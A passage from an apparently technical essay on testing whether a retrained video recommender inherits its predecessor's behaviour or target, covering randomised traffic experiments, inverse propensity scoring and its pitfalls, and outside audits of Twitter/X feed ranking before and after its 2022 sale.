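The equal volumes in step 2 matter because random data are usually scarce. *AutoDebias* (2021) trained the same simple model on skewed ratings and on a small set of random ones. The model trained only on the random ratings did worse on most measures, which the paper attributes to overfitting. If engineers compared a year of logs with a week of random displays, the successors trained on random displays might differ from the predecessor only because they had learned so little. Equal numbers of displays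 may still contain unequal numbers of clicks, so engineers should also check that these successors predict well on held-out random displays.

Experimenters can also easily change the data by accident when they change the target. *Clicks Versus Conversion* drew its three training sets from the same 12 weeks of logs and gave each three million displays. But each set included only lists on which the user had taken the target action at least once, so the click model and the order model learned from partly different lists.

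### Reading the scores

Agreement here means the average share of the predecessor's ten videos that the successor also recommends. The effect of the data is the drop in agreement when random traffic replaces the logs, averaged over the two targets. The effect of the target is the drop when the new target replaces the old one, averaged over the two kinds of data:

$$\text{data} = \tfrac12\big[(A_{LO}-A_{RO})+(A_{LN}-A_{RN})\big]$$

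$$\text{target} = \tfrac12\big[(A_{LO}-A_{LN})+(A_{RO}-A_{RN})\big]$$

$L$ and $R$ stand for logs and random traffic, and $O$ and $N$ for the old and new targets. Here are two possible outcomes:

| | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| logs/old | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| logs/new | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| random/old | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| random/new | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Effect of data | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Effect of target | 0.05 | 0.35 |

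The first outcome indicates inherited behaviour, because training on random data lowers the agreement by 0.30 even when the successor is still optimised for clicks, while changing the target makes little difference.

In the second outcome, the target causes the resemblance. The predecessor was probably good at getting clicks, so any competent system trained to get clicks will recommend most of the same videos, whatever its training data. In both outcomes, the agreement of about 0.5 that remains under random/new probably comes from shared filters and from videos that do well on either target.

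These scores also help engineers interpret the successor that the platform runs. Suppose the owner says this successor now targets full viewings, but its agreement with the predecessor is 0.88. In the second outcome, that score is close to those of the systems trained for clicks and far from those of the systems trained for full viewings, so some part of the pipeline probably still uses the old target. In the first outcome, 0.88 lies between the scores for logs/old and logs/new and gives almost no evidence about the target.

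#### When data and target interact

Averages can be misleading if the effect of the data depends on the target. Suppose the four scores, in the same order as in the table, are 0.90, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.50. Random data reduce agreement by 0.30 under the old target but by 0.05 under the new one, and the average reduction of 0.175 is far from both. The resemblance requires both the skewed logs and the old target. This could happen if the predecessor put certain videos at the top of the page, where they attracted clicks but few full viewings. Only a model trained on clicks would then learn from the logs to favour those videos.

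When the four scores are 0.90, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.50, keeping either the old data or the old target is enough to preserve the resemblance. Changing one of them reduces agreement by 0.05, but changing both reduces it by 0.40, much as replacing both old components did in the earlier component-swap example. Engineers should therefore publish all four scores and be cautious about interactions near the top of the scale, since agreement cannot exceed 1.

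#### Chance differences between models

Two successors can rank items differently even if engineers train them in the same way. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023) trained recommenders twice on the same data from different random starting weights. Accuracy almost always differed by less than 1%, but the rankings differed considerably. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022) removed the randomness from training and made a very small change to the data. The top ten changed for every user, even though overall accuracy stayed the same.

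Engineers should therefore repeat the whole experiment with several sets of starting weights. If each score varies independently between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.03, each effect estimated from a single repetition has a standard error of 0.03, and a target effect of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Averaging over five repetitions reduces the standard error to about 0.013.

### Testing whether a successor pursues the old target

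The four-way experiment explains why a retrained system resembles its predecessor, but the system in use may still contain an old target that the engineers overlooked. Three further tests check for this directly.

#### New items that set habit against target

Suppose the predecessor rarely showed videos longer than ten minutes. The engineers add 50 pairs of new videos. Each pair has a short video that is clicked in 8% of random displays and a long one that is clicked in 20%. The engineers choose pairs in which both videos have the same rate of full viewings, so neither scores higher on the new target.

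They then retrain the successor on data that include random displays of these videos. If the successor copies its predecessor's behaviour, it should mostly rank the short videos first, because they resemble what the predecessor used to show. If it optimizes for clicks, it should rank the long ones first, and if it optimizes for full viewings, it should rank each kind first about half the time. If the long video ranks first in 45 of the 50 pairs, the old target, clicks, is the best of the three explanations.

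#### Reversing the link between item type and clicks

The engineers can also copy the training data and swap the click rates of short and long videos, without changing how often the app displayed each. They then retrain the successor in the usual way. If it switches from recommending long videos to recommending short ones, its training follows clicks. This test applies Kenton and colleagues' criterion for an agent, so retraining is essential, because a finished model would not respond to the change.

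Skewed logs can hide a model's response to reversed click rates. Suppose short and long videos have the same figures as A and B in the earlier example, with short videos shown in 900 of 1,000 requests and long ones in 100, and click rates of 0.10 and 0.20. A model that counts unshown videos as rejections learns 0.09 clicks per request for short videos and 0.02 for long ones. After the reversal it learns 0.18 and 0.01, so it ranks short videos first both times despite being trained on clicks. With 500 random displays of each, it learns 0.05 for short videos and 0.10 for long ones before the reversal, and 0.10 and 0.05 after it, so it switches from ranking long videos first to ranking short ones first. Engineers should therefore run the test on both kinds of data. If the successor follows the reversal only on random data, its training does target clicks, but the skew in the logs outweighs the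 difference in click rates.

Editing a copy of the data does not affect users. A live reversal, such as giving long videos dull thumbnails, would also test parts of the pipeline that do not learn from this file, but it would make the app worse for people in the test.

#### Beating the predecessor

A successor that only copies its predecessor can still get more clicks, because copying can average out a noisy predecessor's errors. Suppose three videos have click rates of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the predecessor shows the best one 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. It gets clicks on 25.5% of displays. A copy that reproduces this mix gets the same rate, but a copy that always shows the predecessor's most frequent choice gets 30% without learning anything from clicks.

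Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a chess model can outperform the players it learned from. They trained models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, provided they nearly always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability. The researchers also proved that, in their setting, a perfect imitator that samples moves in proportion to their probabilities can never beat the best of its sources.

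The averaging has limits, since the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers found that the method works only when the data is varied enough for different players to make different mistakes. A recommender trained on logs from several predecessors might benefit in the same way. Zhang and colleagues prove that a copy can beat all its sources when each is good at a different kind of case and chooses at random elsewhere. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways a model can surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation.

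A fairer test is to compare the successor with a version of the predecessor that always shows its most frequent choice. Averaging the predecessor's choices cannot correct a mistake it made most of the time. If the successor gets more clicks on the requests where the predecessor was usually wrong, copying is a poor explanation for the improvement.

A model can have the right target and still fail to beat its predecessor, so that failure is weaker evidence of a wrong target than it looks. In *Clicks Versus Conversion*, the model trained on clicks did not get significantly more clicks than the shop's existing ranking by customers' behaviour, because that ranking already captured click patterns well and left little room to improve.

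### How much traffic to randomise

Random recommendations are usually worse than ordinary ones. The best public estimate of the difference comes from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. For about two weeks in 2022, it sometimes replaced one video in a user's feed with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. Gao, Li and colleagues released the records in *KuaiRand* (2022). In *When Category Means Move* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared random and ordinary displays for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 33.6% of a video the app recommended and 13.3% of one it inserted at random.

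At those rates, randomising 1% of displays would reduce average viewing by about 0.6%, not counting users who left out of annoyance. The comparison is rough because the records do not show where in the feed a video appeared. The effect on users can also be worse in other systems. *Causal Transfer Random Forest* (2020) reports that Microsoft's Bing Ads randomised less than 1% of its traffic because the cost to users was "very high".

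Other methods disrupt the service less. For a small fraction of requests, *ACT* (2025) shows two randomly chosen candidates in prominent positions, then uses the responses to tune the weights in a ranking formula. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a system that used 6% of user traffic to explore a tenth of its fresh videos and reduced overall engagement by only 0.05%. But an algorithm chose which fresh videos to show to whom, so such records are not a direct substitute for random traffic.

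Short tests may exaggerate how much exploration harms engagement. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that ordinary tests often find a neutral or negative effect because the benefits take time to appear. When they reserved places on a short-video platform for new and rarely seen videos, the number of such videos that gained more than 10,000 positive responses within three months rose by 48%. Showing videos uniformly at random would probably be a less efficient way to find good ones.

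#### Sample size and duration

The amount of random traffic needed depends mainly on how many videos the successors must learn about and the smallest difference in click rate that matters. To distinguish a click rate of 10% from one of 12%, the app needs about 3,600 displays of each video, which give a standard error of about 0.007 for the difference. For 500 videos, that is 1.8 million displays. If the app makes 10 million displays a day and randomises 1% of them, collecting this data takes 18 days. Estimating the rates separately for ten groups of users would take 180 days, unless the model can use data from one group to estimate rates for another.

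The logs and the random traffic should cover the same dates, preferably whole weeks, because the videos and users' interests change. Measuring real clicks requires a live test, but comparing agreement afterwards does not. The live test in *Clicks Versus Conversion* ran for 12 days, with about 1.8 million displays of the recommendation panel per version.

If the successors keep learning during a live test, they can learn from one another's data, which contaminates the comparison. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a test in which some countries received an algorithm that boosted recent content. Among the other countries, those with more content in common with the treated countries also engaged more with the boosted content, which suggests that the ordinary algorithm had learned from data the boosted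 one produced. In the four-way experiment, the successors trained on logs could likewise start learning from videos that the random successors had discovered.

Training each successor only on its own users' responses reduces this bias, but Brennan and colleagues warn that less data can harm some algorithms more than others. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead keeps the shared data and weights each record by how likely it is to come from each version. The simplest solution for this experiment is to stop all four successors from learning until the live test ends.

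### What researchers have published

No published recommender experiment appears to include all four successors. *Clicks Versus Conversion* covers the change of target but not the change of data. Its order model increased the value of goods sold by more than five times as much as its click model did, with slightly fewer clicks, so changing the target can matter even when the logs come from the same source.

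Pinterest's comparison of random and ordinary training data, described earlier, covers the data half, as does Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*. The researchers started from records of news articles that Yahoo had shown at random on its front page. They went through these displays in order and kept only those on which a chosen model, acting as the predecessor, would have picked the same article. This gave them the logs that such a predecessor would have produced. They then trained and tested successors on those logs, using two methods, BPR and WARP, that learn to rank clicked items above others. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when clicked articles appear nearer the top of the list:

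| Source of the logs | BPR successor | WARP successor |
|---|---|---|
| Random displays | 0.222 | 0.240 |
| BPR predecessor | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| WARP predecessor | 0.804 | 0.802 |

WARP did better on random displays, and BPR did better on its own logs. Jadidinejad and colleagues conclude that testing on a predecessor's logs and testing on random data can favour different successors. However, these differences are well within the margins of error (0.025 to 0.099). The much larger gap between the rows is clearer evidence that the predecessor matters, though part of that gap may arise because the predecessor's logs concentrate on fewer articles and are easier to predict.

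When the predecessor explored by choosing articles at random, with better odds for higher-scoring ones, the logs covered more articles and BPR lost its lead on its own logs (0.796 to WARP's 0.797). Exploration seems to reduce the predecessor's influence, but this change is also too small to be sure of. Most scores fell, in one case from about 0.80 to 0.58. Each score comes from a test on its own logs, so the lower scores may reflect a harder test rather than worse successors. The researchers varied only the data and did not compare the successors' recommendations with the predecessor's.

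*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports a complete two-by-two experiment on language models, though it addresses a different question. Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to know why reinforcement learning makes a model forget fewer old skills than training on fixed examples does. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and also learns from wrong ones, and other researchers had attributed the difference to learning from wrong answers. Comparing only the two usual methods could not have separated these explanations, because the methods differ in both respects. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations on science questions. The two methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they learned from wrong ones.

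#### Public randomised data

Outside researchers can attempt parts of the four-way experiment with public data. Gao and colleagues list the main options:

| Dataset | Random records | Items | Feedback | Main limits for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 54,000 | 1,000 | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Small, one kind of feedback, no dates |
| Open Bandit | 2.7 million | 80 | Clicks | One kind of feedback, no user identities |
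| KuaiRand | 1.2 million | 7,583 | 12 signals, including clicks, likes and viewing time | Insertion probability undisclosed, positions missing |

Researchers can use Yahoo! R3 and Open Bandit to compare data sources but not targets, because each dataset records only one kind of feedback. Open Bandit, the fashion-shop logs that Saito and colleagues released, does include the probability of each display.

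KuaiRand comes closest to allowing all four successors. Researchers could train on ordinary or random displays, with clicks as the old target and long viewings as the new one. But they cannot query Kuaishou's own recommenders, so they could measure agreement only with the recorded choices. Jadidinejad and colleagues' method of building a predecessor would not help much, because it keeps a random display only if the predecessor would have chosen the same item. If the predecessor can choose from the whole pool, that happens about once in 7,583 displays, which would leave about 156 records.

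The old system also has some influence on KuaiRand's random records. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out that the app chose the inserted videos at random, but the viewing histories that researchers use as inputs come from the ordinary feed. A platform that runs its own experiment has the same problem and should repeat the experiment without those histories.

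The skew in Kuaishou's logs may also matter less for some choices than for others. Zhang and colleagues found that viewing levels differed greatly between ordinary and random displays, but 38 video categories ranked similarly in both, with a correlation of 0.78 and seven of the top ten in common. A successor that only chose between categories might therefore change little if it were trained on random data.

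### How the experiment can mislead

If the two targets favour nearly the same videos, the effect of the target will be small whatever the successors have inherited. Suppose the ten best videos for clicks and the ten best for full viewings have 9.5 videos in common on average. Switching perfectly from one list to the other replaces only half a video per request, so agreement with the predecessor can change by at most 0.05, which is the target effect in the first outcome above. The data effect of 0.30 would still indicate inherited behaviour, but the experiment would have had almost no chance of detecting the target's influence. Engineers can check the overlap beforehand by estimating the best list for each target from random data.

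Weights carried over from the predecessor can make all four successors resemble it, hiding the effects of both data and target. The risk may be greatest for recommenders trained on reward. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a common form of reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward ends at whichever of the best policies is closest to its starting point. If two videos serve the new target equally well, a successor that starts from the old weights would tend to keep the predecessor's preference between them. The earlier check for old weights also works here, but it requires a second set of four successors.

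Random displays also cannot undo the predecessor's effects on its users. If years of bread videos have made people fond of bread, random/old will learn that bread gets clicks and recommend it too. The engineers would then attribute the resemblance to the target, when the predecessor caused it by changing people's tastes. Comparing new users with long-standing ones, as suggested earlier, would help, but the two groups may differ in other ways. A better comparison would need a group of users whom the platform had kept off the predecessor from the start, and few platforms are likely to have one.

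## Correcting the logs when randomised traffic is missing

The new owner of a recommender may find that the platform never randomised any traffic. If the logs record the predecessor's probability of showing each item, engineers can still use those probabilities to estimate what the successor would have learned from random displays.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Take the earlier app whose predecessor showed video A on 900 of 1,000 requests, for 90 clicks, and video B on the other 100, for 20 clicks. (All numbers for the app are invented.) The propensities are 0.9 and 0.1. The logs therefore hold about nine-tenths of the clicks A would have drawn if the app had always shown it, but only a tenth of B's. Dividing by the propensities fills in the rest:

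$$\frac{90}{0.9}=100,\qquad \frac{20}{0.1}=200$$

Over 1,000 requests, that gives click rates of 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B.

In general, let $O_n$ be 1 if the app showed the item on request $n$ and 0 otherwise, let $c_n$ be 1 if the user would click on it when shown, and let $p_n$ be the propensity. The estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{O_n\,c_n}{p_n}$$

Since $O_n$ equals 1 with probability $p_n$, the average value of $O_n/p_n$ is 1, and each request contributes $c_n$ on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the predecessor's random choices were repeated many times. This holds for any propensities above zero.

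Statisticians call the method *inverse propensity scoring*, or IPS. To estimate how many clicks a whole new policy $\pi$ would get, engineers multiply each logged response by the new policy's probability of making that choice, as in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025):

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n w_n c_n,\qquad w_n=\frac{\pi(a_n\mid x_n)}{\pi_0(a_n\mid x_n)}$$

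Engineers can train a click model on the logs by dividing the loss on each display by that display's propensity. The 900 displays of A then have the same total weight as the 100 displays of B, just as A and B would have equal weight on average in random data.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied this approach to training rating predictors. The paper compares recommending a film to giving a patient a drug, since in both cases we see only the outcome of the chosen treatment. It defines the propensity as the chance that a rating appears in the data.

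To test the method, they filled in the gaps in a set of film ratings with a model, so that they knew every answer, then revealed about 5% of the ratings, with high ratings more likely to appear. They scored several sets of deliberately flawed predictions. One set gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to some four-star films:

| Films wrongly given five stars | True average error | Uncorrected estimate | IPS estimate |
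|---|---|---|---|
| One-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The uncorrected estimate preferred the worse predictions, because one-star ratings rarely appeared in the data.

They also trained models on real ratings and tested them on ratings of randomly chosen items. The correction reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989 for songs and from 1.202 to 1.093 for coats. But they needed a small sample of random ratings to estimate the propensities for songs, so only the much smaller improvement for coats shows what the correction can do without random data. In both datasets, the skew came from what people chose to rate, not from a known earlier recommender.

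### Using the correction as a test

Engineers can train two successors on the same logs, for the same target and from the same starting weights, but correct the logs for only one of them. If the uncorrected successor shares 90% of its recommendations with the predecessor and the corrected one shares only 60%, much of the resemblance came from exposure.

If the corrected successor still shares about 90%, the skew that the weights correct is not the explanation. This does not show an inherited objective, since other causes, such as shared filters, could also be responsible. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* notes that even a model that fully resists exposure bias may not find the true ranking, because other biases can remain. Engineers would still need discriminating cases to test for the old target. Where a platform can randomise, the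 four-way experiment described earlier is a stronger test because it does not rely on recorded or estimated propensities.

### Two refinements

Suppose that, by chance, the predecessor showed B 120 times instead of 100 and got 24 clicks. B's click rate is still 0.20, but IPS gives 24/0.1/1,000, or 0.24. The *self-normalised* estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of requests:

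$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_n w_n c_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

For a policy that always shows B, this is 240/1,200, or 0.20. The refinement usually reduces the variance and adds a small bias. In one test by Schnabel and colleagues, it cut the standard deviation of the estimated error from 0.031 to 0.012, but it did not consistently improve estimates of ranking quality.

The *doubly robust* estimate starts from a model's predictions $\hat q$ and uses the weighted logs only to correct the model's errors:

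$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_n)\,\hat q(x_n,a)+w_n\big(c_n-\hat q(x_n,a_n)\big)\Big]$$

If the model predicts 0.15 for B, the correction from the logs with 24 clicks is $10\times(24-18)/1{,}000=0.06$. The corrected estimate is 0.21, which is closer to the truth than 0.24.

The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right. Suppose B has its original 20 clicks, but the platform recorded B's propensity as 0.2 instead of 0.1. IPS then gives B a click rate of 0.10, no better than A's. If the model correctly predicts 0.20, its errors on B average zero, so the doubly robust estimate remains 0.20. If both the propensities and the predictions are wrong, the estimate can be wrong on average.

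### Correction over many rounds of retraining

Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* that training without correcting for exposure can cause a recommender to gradually drop relevant items that users rarely see. In their example, a system suggests papers to cite. A machine-learning researcher has a 90% chance of coming across a paper from their own field and a 60% chance of coming across a physics paper. The researcher would cite 80% of the papers they see from either field, so the recorded citation rates are 72% and 48%.

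If each new system recommends papers in proportion to the citations its predecessor's recommendations earned, the ratio of machine-learning to physics papers grows by a factor of $c=0.72/0.48=1.5$ each round. Starting from equal shares, machine learning's share after $t$ rounds is

$$1-\frac{1}{1+c^{\,t}}$$

This rises from 60% after one round to 88% after five and 98% after ten, although the two fields are equally relevant. The formula holds in the limit as the number of papers grows, and its proof assumes that researchers cite only recommended papers. The system also divides citations by the total number of papers instead of the number it recommended, which is another case of counting unshown items as rejections.

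With the correction, $c$ becomes the ratio of the citation rates among papers that researchers have seen. That ratio is 1 here, so the shares stay equal. However, the correction in this proof accounts only for researchers' fixed chance of coming across each kind of paper, not for how often the system recommended it. If researchers would cite 60% of the physics papers they saw instead of 80%, physics would fall to about 5% of recommendations after ten rounds, even with the correction.

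Gupta and colleagues also simulated exposure and citations for 41,600 real papers. Without correction, 67% of the citations their model predicted were truly relevant, compared with 82% to 83% for their three corrected versions. They estimated the propensities from the citations alone, with an average error of 19% in the version they checked. The simulation made the propensities easier to estimate because exposure depended only on the two papers' fields, as their model assumed.

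*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* takes its propensities from the recommender itself. A platform that has kept its previous model can calculate how likely that model was to recommend each item. Ordinary propensity weighting fails if the platform never shows a user the same item twice, because the item's propensity drops to zero after the first display. The paper's method, CAFL, fills these gaps with responses from times when the platform could have shown the item, assuming that users' responses do not change over time.

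In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared error on randomly chosen items from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. In two other simulated environments, it predicted better than uncorrected training but usually worse than training on random data.

CAFL made different users' recommendations less alike in one of those environments and more alike in the other. Training on random data also made them more alike in the second environment, so the feedback loop there had apparently been making them less alike. Because correction can change similarity in either direction, engineers testing for inherited behaviour should compare the corrected feed directly with the predecessor's.

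### How the correction fails

#### Items the predecessor never showed

If the predecessor never showed video C, the logs contain no responses to C for IPS to reweight, so IPS estimates that a policy of always showing C would get no clicks. A successor trained to maximise this estimate will avoid C, just as its predecessor did. Because the two systems still behave alike after the correction, an analyst might wrongly suspect that the successor inherited its predecessor's objective.

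The average weight should be about 1 for a policy that stays within the support, and a much lower average is a warning that the logs don't cover some of the policy's choices. For a policy that shows B half the time and C half the time, the 100 displays of B each have a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, so the average over 1,000 requests is 0.5. It is below 1 because the logs contain no displays of C. Self-normalising divides by this average, which hides the problem and in effect judges the policy on B alone, so engineers should check the average first.

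*Joint Policy-Value Learning for Recommendation* (Jeunen, Rohde and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem in simulated shops with 10, 25 or 100 products. One logging policy showed users only products they had already viewed. Ordinary click models tended to do badly on that policy's logs, because a system that picks the product with the highest prediction will sometimes pick one whose appeal the model has badly overestimated.

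Their solution was to train one set of parameters $\theta$ on two goals at once:

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_n c_n\frac{\pi_\theta(a_n\mid x_n)}{\pi_0(a_n\mid x_n)}+\alpha\,\ell(\theta)$$

The first term is the weighted number of clicks. The second, $\ell(\theta)$, rewards accurate click predictions, so the model also learns from displays that nobody clicked on. This combination got the most clicks in nearly all of their tests, with the clearest gains where products were missing from the logs. But they chose $\alpha$ by running simulated live tests on new users, which an owner with only old logs cannot do.

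#### Rankers that leave nothing to chance

If the predecessor always showed its top-scoring item, all the weights are 1 and the corrected successor is identical to the uncorrected one. Such a match means the test could not have detected any effect of exposure.

Using A's and B's overall shares of displays as propensities does not solve the problem. In the earlier example where the predecessor showed B only to readers of a baking newsletter, the click counts are the same as in the original example, so IPS again gives B a click rate of 0.20. The true rate across all users is 0.065. If the logs do not record who reads the newsletter, an analyst cannot tell the two cases apart.

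For ranked lists, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) uses the randomness in people's clicks in place of randomised traffic. It weights what happens after a click by the item's chance of being clicked under the new policy, divided by its chance under the old one. In the paper's example, an item whose chance of a click rises from 20% under the old policy to 48% under the new one gets a weight of 2.4.

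This method can work only if the old lists contained every item the new policy would show. The main simulation guaranteed this because every list contained all six items. In a test using data from Kuaishou, where each list contained six of ten videos, the estimates were noticeably biased but still more accurate than those of the older methods. The method is also more useful for purchases or viewing time than for clicks, because it needs the click probabilities as an input, and those are what engineers would be trying to estimate if clicks were the target.

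#### Wrong propensities

Engineers have to estimate any propensities that the platform did not record. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) does this for data without exposure logs. B's true propensity is 0.1 and its true click rate is 0.20. If engineers assume a propensity of $\hat p$ for B, IPS multiplies the true click rate by $0.1/\hat p$. The estimate is 0.40 if they assume 0.05, and 0.10 if they assume 0.2.

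A simple check is to add up $1/\hat p$ over the displays of B. The sum should be close to the number of requests. An assumed propensity of 0.2 fails the check because it gives 500 instead of 1,000. The newsletter case would pass, because 0.1 is the correct average even though it is wrong for every user.

Rough propensity estimates can still be better than none. In simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, corrected evaluations were never less accurate than uncorrected ones, even when propensities were poorly estimated. Gupta and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, two of their corrections reduce bias if every estimate lies between $p/(2-p)$ and 1, where $p$ is the true propensity. For a true propensity of 0.1, that range is about 0.053 to 1. Overestimating a small propensity is therefore safer than underestimating it, but an overestimate leaves more of the predecessor's skew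 in the data.

#### Exploding variance

If the predecessor had shown B on only 1% of requests, the logs would contain about ten displays and two clicks, each standing for 100 clicks. One more click would raise the estimate from 0.20 to 0.30. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_n w_n\big)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

The training weight $w_n$ is one over the propensity. The original 1,000 records are equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones, and the records with B at 1% are equivalent to about 40.

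The corrected successor may then move far from its predecessor just because of noise. One sign of this is that successors trained on different random samples of the logs differ. Engineers can also shuffle the weights among the records and retrain. The shuffled weights add similar noise without correcting the skew, so if the successor trained with them moves just as far, the corrected successor's movement is not evidence about exposure.

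The correction can also make recommendations worse. When Jeunen and colleagues reweighted their click model, it got significantly fewer clicks in most cases.

Engineers often limit the variance by capping the weights, but this can restore the predecessor's behaviour. With a cap of 20, B's two clicks count as only 40, its estimated click rate falls to 0.04, and the successor chooses A again. Jeunen and colleagues note that several other remedies also keep a new policy close to the logging policy. Engineers should therefore report how closely the successor's choices match the predecessor's at several caps. If the match weakens steadily as the cap rises, and shuffled weights do not have the same effect, the cap was probably preserving inherited behaviour.

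While the predecessor is still running, a platform can avoid some of these problems by recording propensities and giving less-favoured items a reasonable chance of being shown. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows how to design a logging policy for later evaluation. It notes that a firm may not know in advance which policies it will want to evaluate, which is especially likely if the platform later changes hands.

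#### Tastes the predecessor changed

Like random displays, the weights cannot undo changes in users' tastes. Suppose users clicked on A 10% of the time at first and 25% after a year of seeing it often, while B stayed at 20%. A model trained on correctly weighted logs from the last month would rank A first, so it would still resemble its predecessor, and the resemblance could again look like an inherited objective.

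If the corrected click rate for A rises over the months among long-standing users but not among new ones, the predecessor may have changed people's tastes. Combining all the months into one estimate would hide this rise. CAFL's basic version assumes stable tastes, though the paper describes an extension for changing tastes.

If the platform has kept its earliest logs, engineers can correct them and train another successor on them. If that successor favours B, this would suggest that users liked B more before the predecessor influenced them, even if they now prefer A.

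## What outsiders can learn from feeds before and after a change

People outside a platform can only compare what its recommender shows to different users, under different settings or at different times. They cannot correct the platform's logs or retrain the recommender. Twitter, now X, is a useful case because researchers measured its feed before and after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022.

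### Twitter's own measurement before the sale

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline by machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. The retraining experiments described earlier would benefit from a group like this, because the ranked feed had never served its members. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of 4% of the other users, who had the ranked feed. Several of the researchers worked for Twitter, and no outsider could have run this comparison.

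They measured *amplification*. Suppose 2% of users with the chronological feed and 5% of users with the ranked feed see a party's tweets on a given day. The party's amplification is then 5/2 − 1, or 150%.

"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" measured how much ranking amplified tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries, compared with a chronological feed, from April to August 2020. In six countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant.

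But when they measured each politician separately, they found no association between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 10 users in the chronological group and 20 in a ranked group of the same size, an amplification of 100%. If one party's politicians reach the same 10 chronological users but different ranked users, the party's total reach rises from 10 to 40, an amplification of 300%. If the other party's politicians reach different chronological users but the same 20 ranked users, the party's reach stays at 20 and its amplification is zero. Two audits of the same feed can therefore produce different results just because one measures amplification by party and the other by politician.

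Huszár and colleagues think they probably underestimated the effect of ranking, because people with the chronological feed also saw posts that others had found through the ranked feed. Twitter had used the comparison to improve its ranking, so the system changed over the years.

Twitter's experiment shows what ranking added to a chronological feed in 2020. It can't show whether the ranking system was copying behaviour in its training data or pursuing a target, because Twitter did not vary the training data or the target between the groups. But if Twitter had kept the control group through its sale and published the same measure every month, outsiders would at least know when the feed changed.

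### Automated accounts

Outsiders can create accounts, decide what each one follows and clicks, and record what the platform shows it. This measures how the feed treats a user whose behaviour is known.

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, ran such accounts around the US midterm elections of November 2022, just as Twitter's ownership changed. Each of 20 accounts began by following one Senate candidate, then added either accounts its existing contacts had retweeted or accounts Twitter suggested. None of the 20 liked or posted anything. In the 18 with usable data, ranking shifted the feed slightly towards right-leaning authors, whatever the politics of the followed accounts. The choice of whom to follow usually affected the feed's partisan skew more than ranking did. Duskin and colleagues offer their results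 as a baseline for judging later versions of the feed.

For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. Each account was controlled by a language model with one of 14 personas based on census and survey data. The model chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed amplified toxic, political and right-leaning posts. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning accounts.

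The 80 accounts for each persona had the same instructions, but some displayed a different age, gender or location. This let the researchers estimate the effect of a displayed attribute while keeping behaviour fixed:

$$\Delta_b(s_1,s_0)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s_1,b]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s_0,b]$$

Here $b$ is the persona's way of behaving, $s_0$ and $s_1$ are two versions of the profile, and $Y$ is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts. The average effects across personas were mostly close to zero, but the effects were clear for some personas and went in different directions. An audit before and after a sale could likewise find no average change even if the feed had changed a lot for particular groups.

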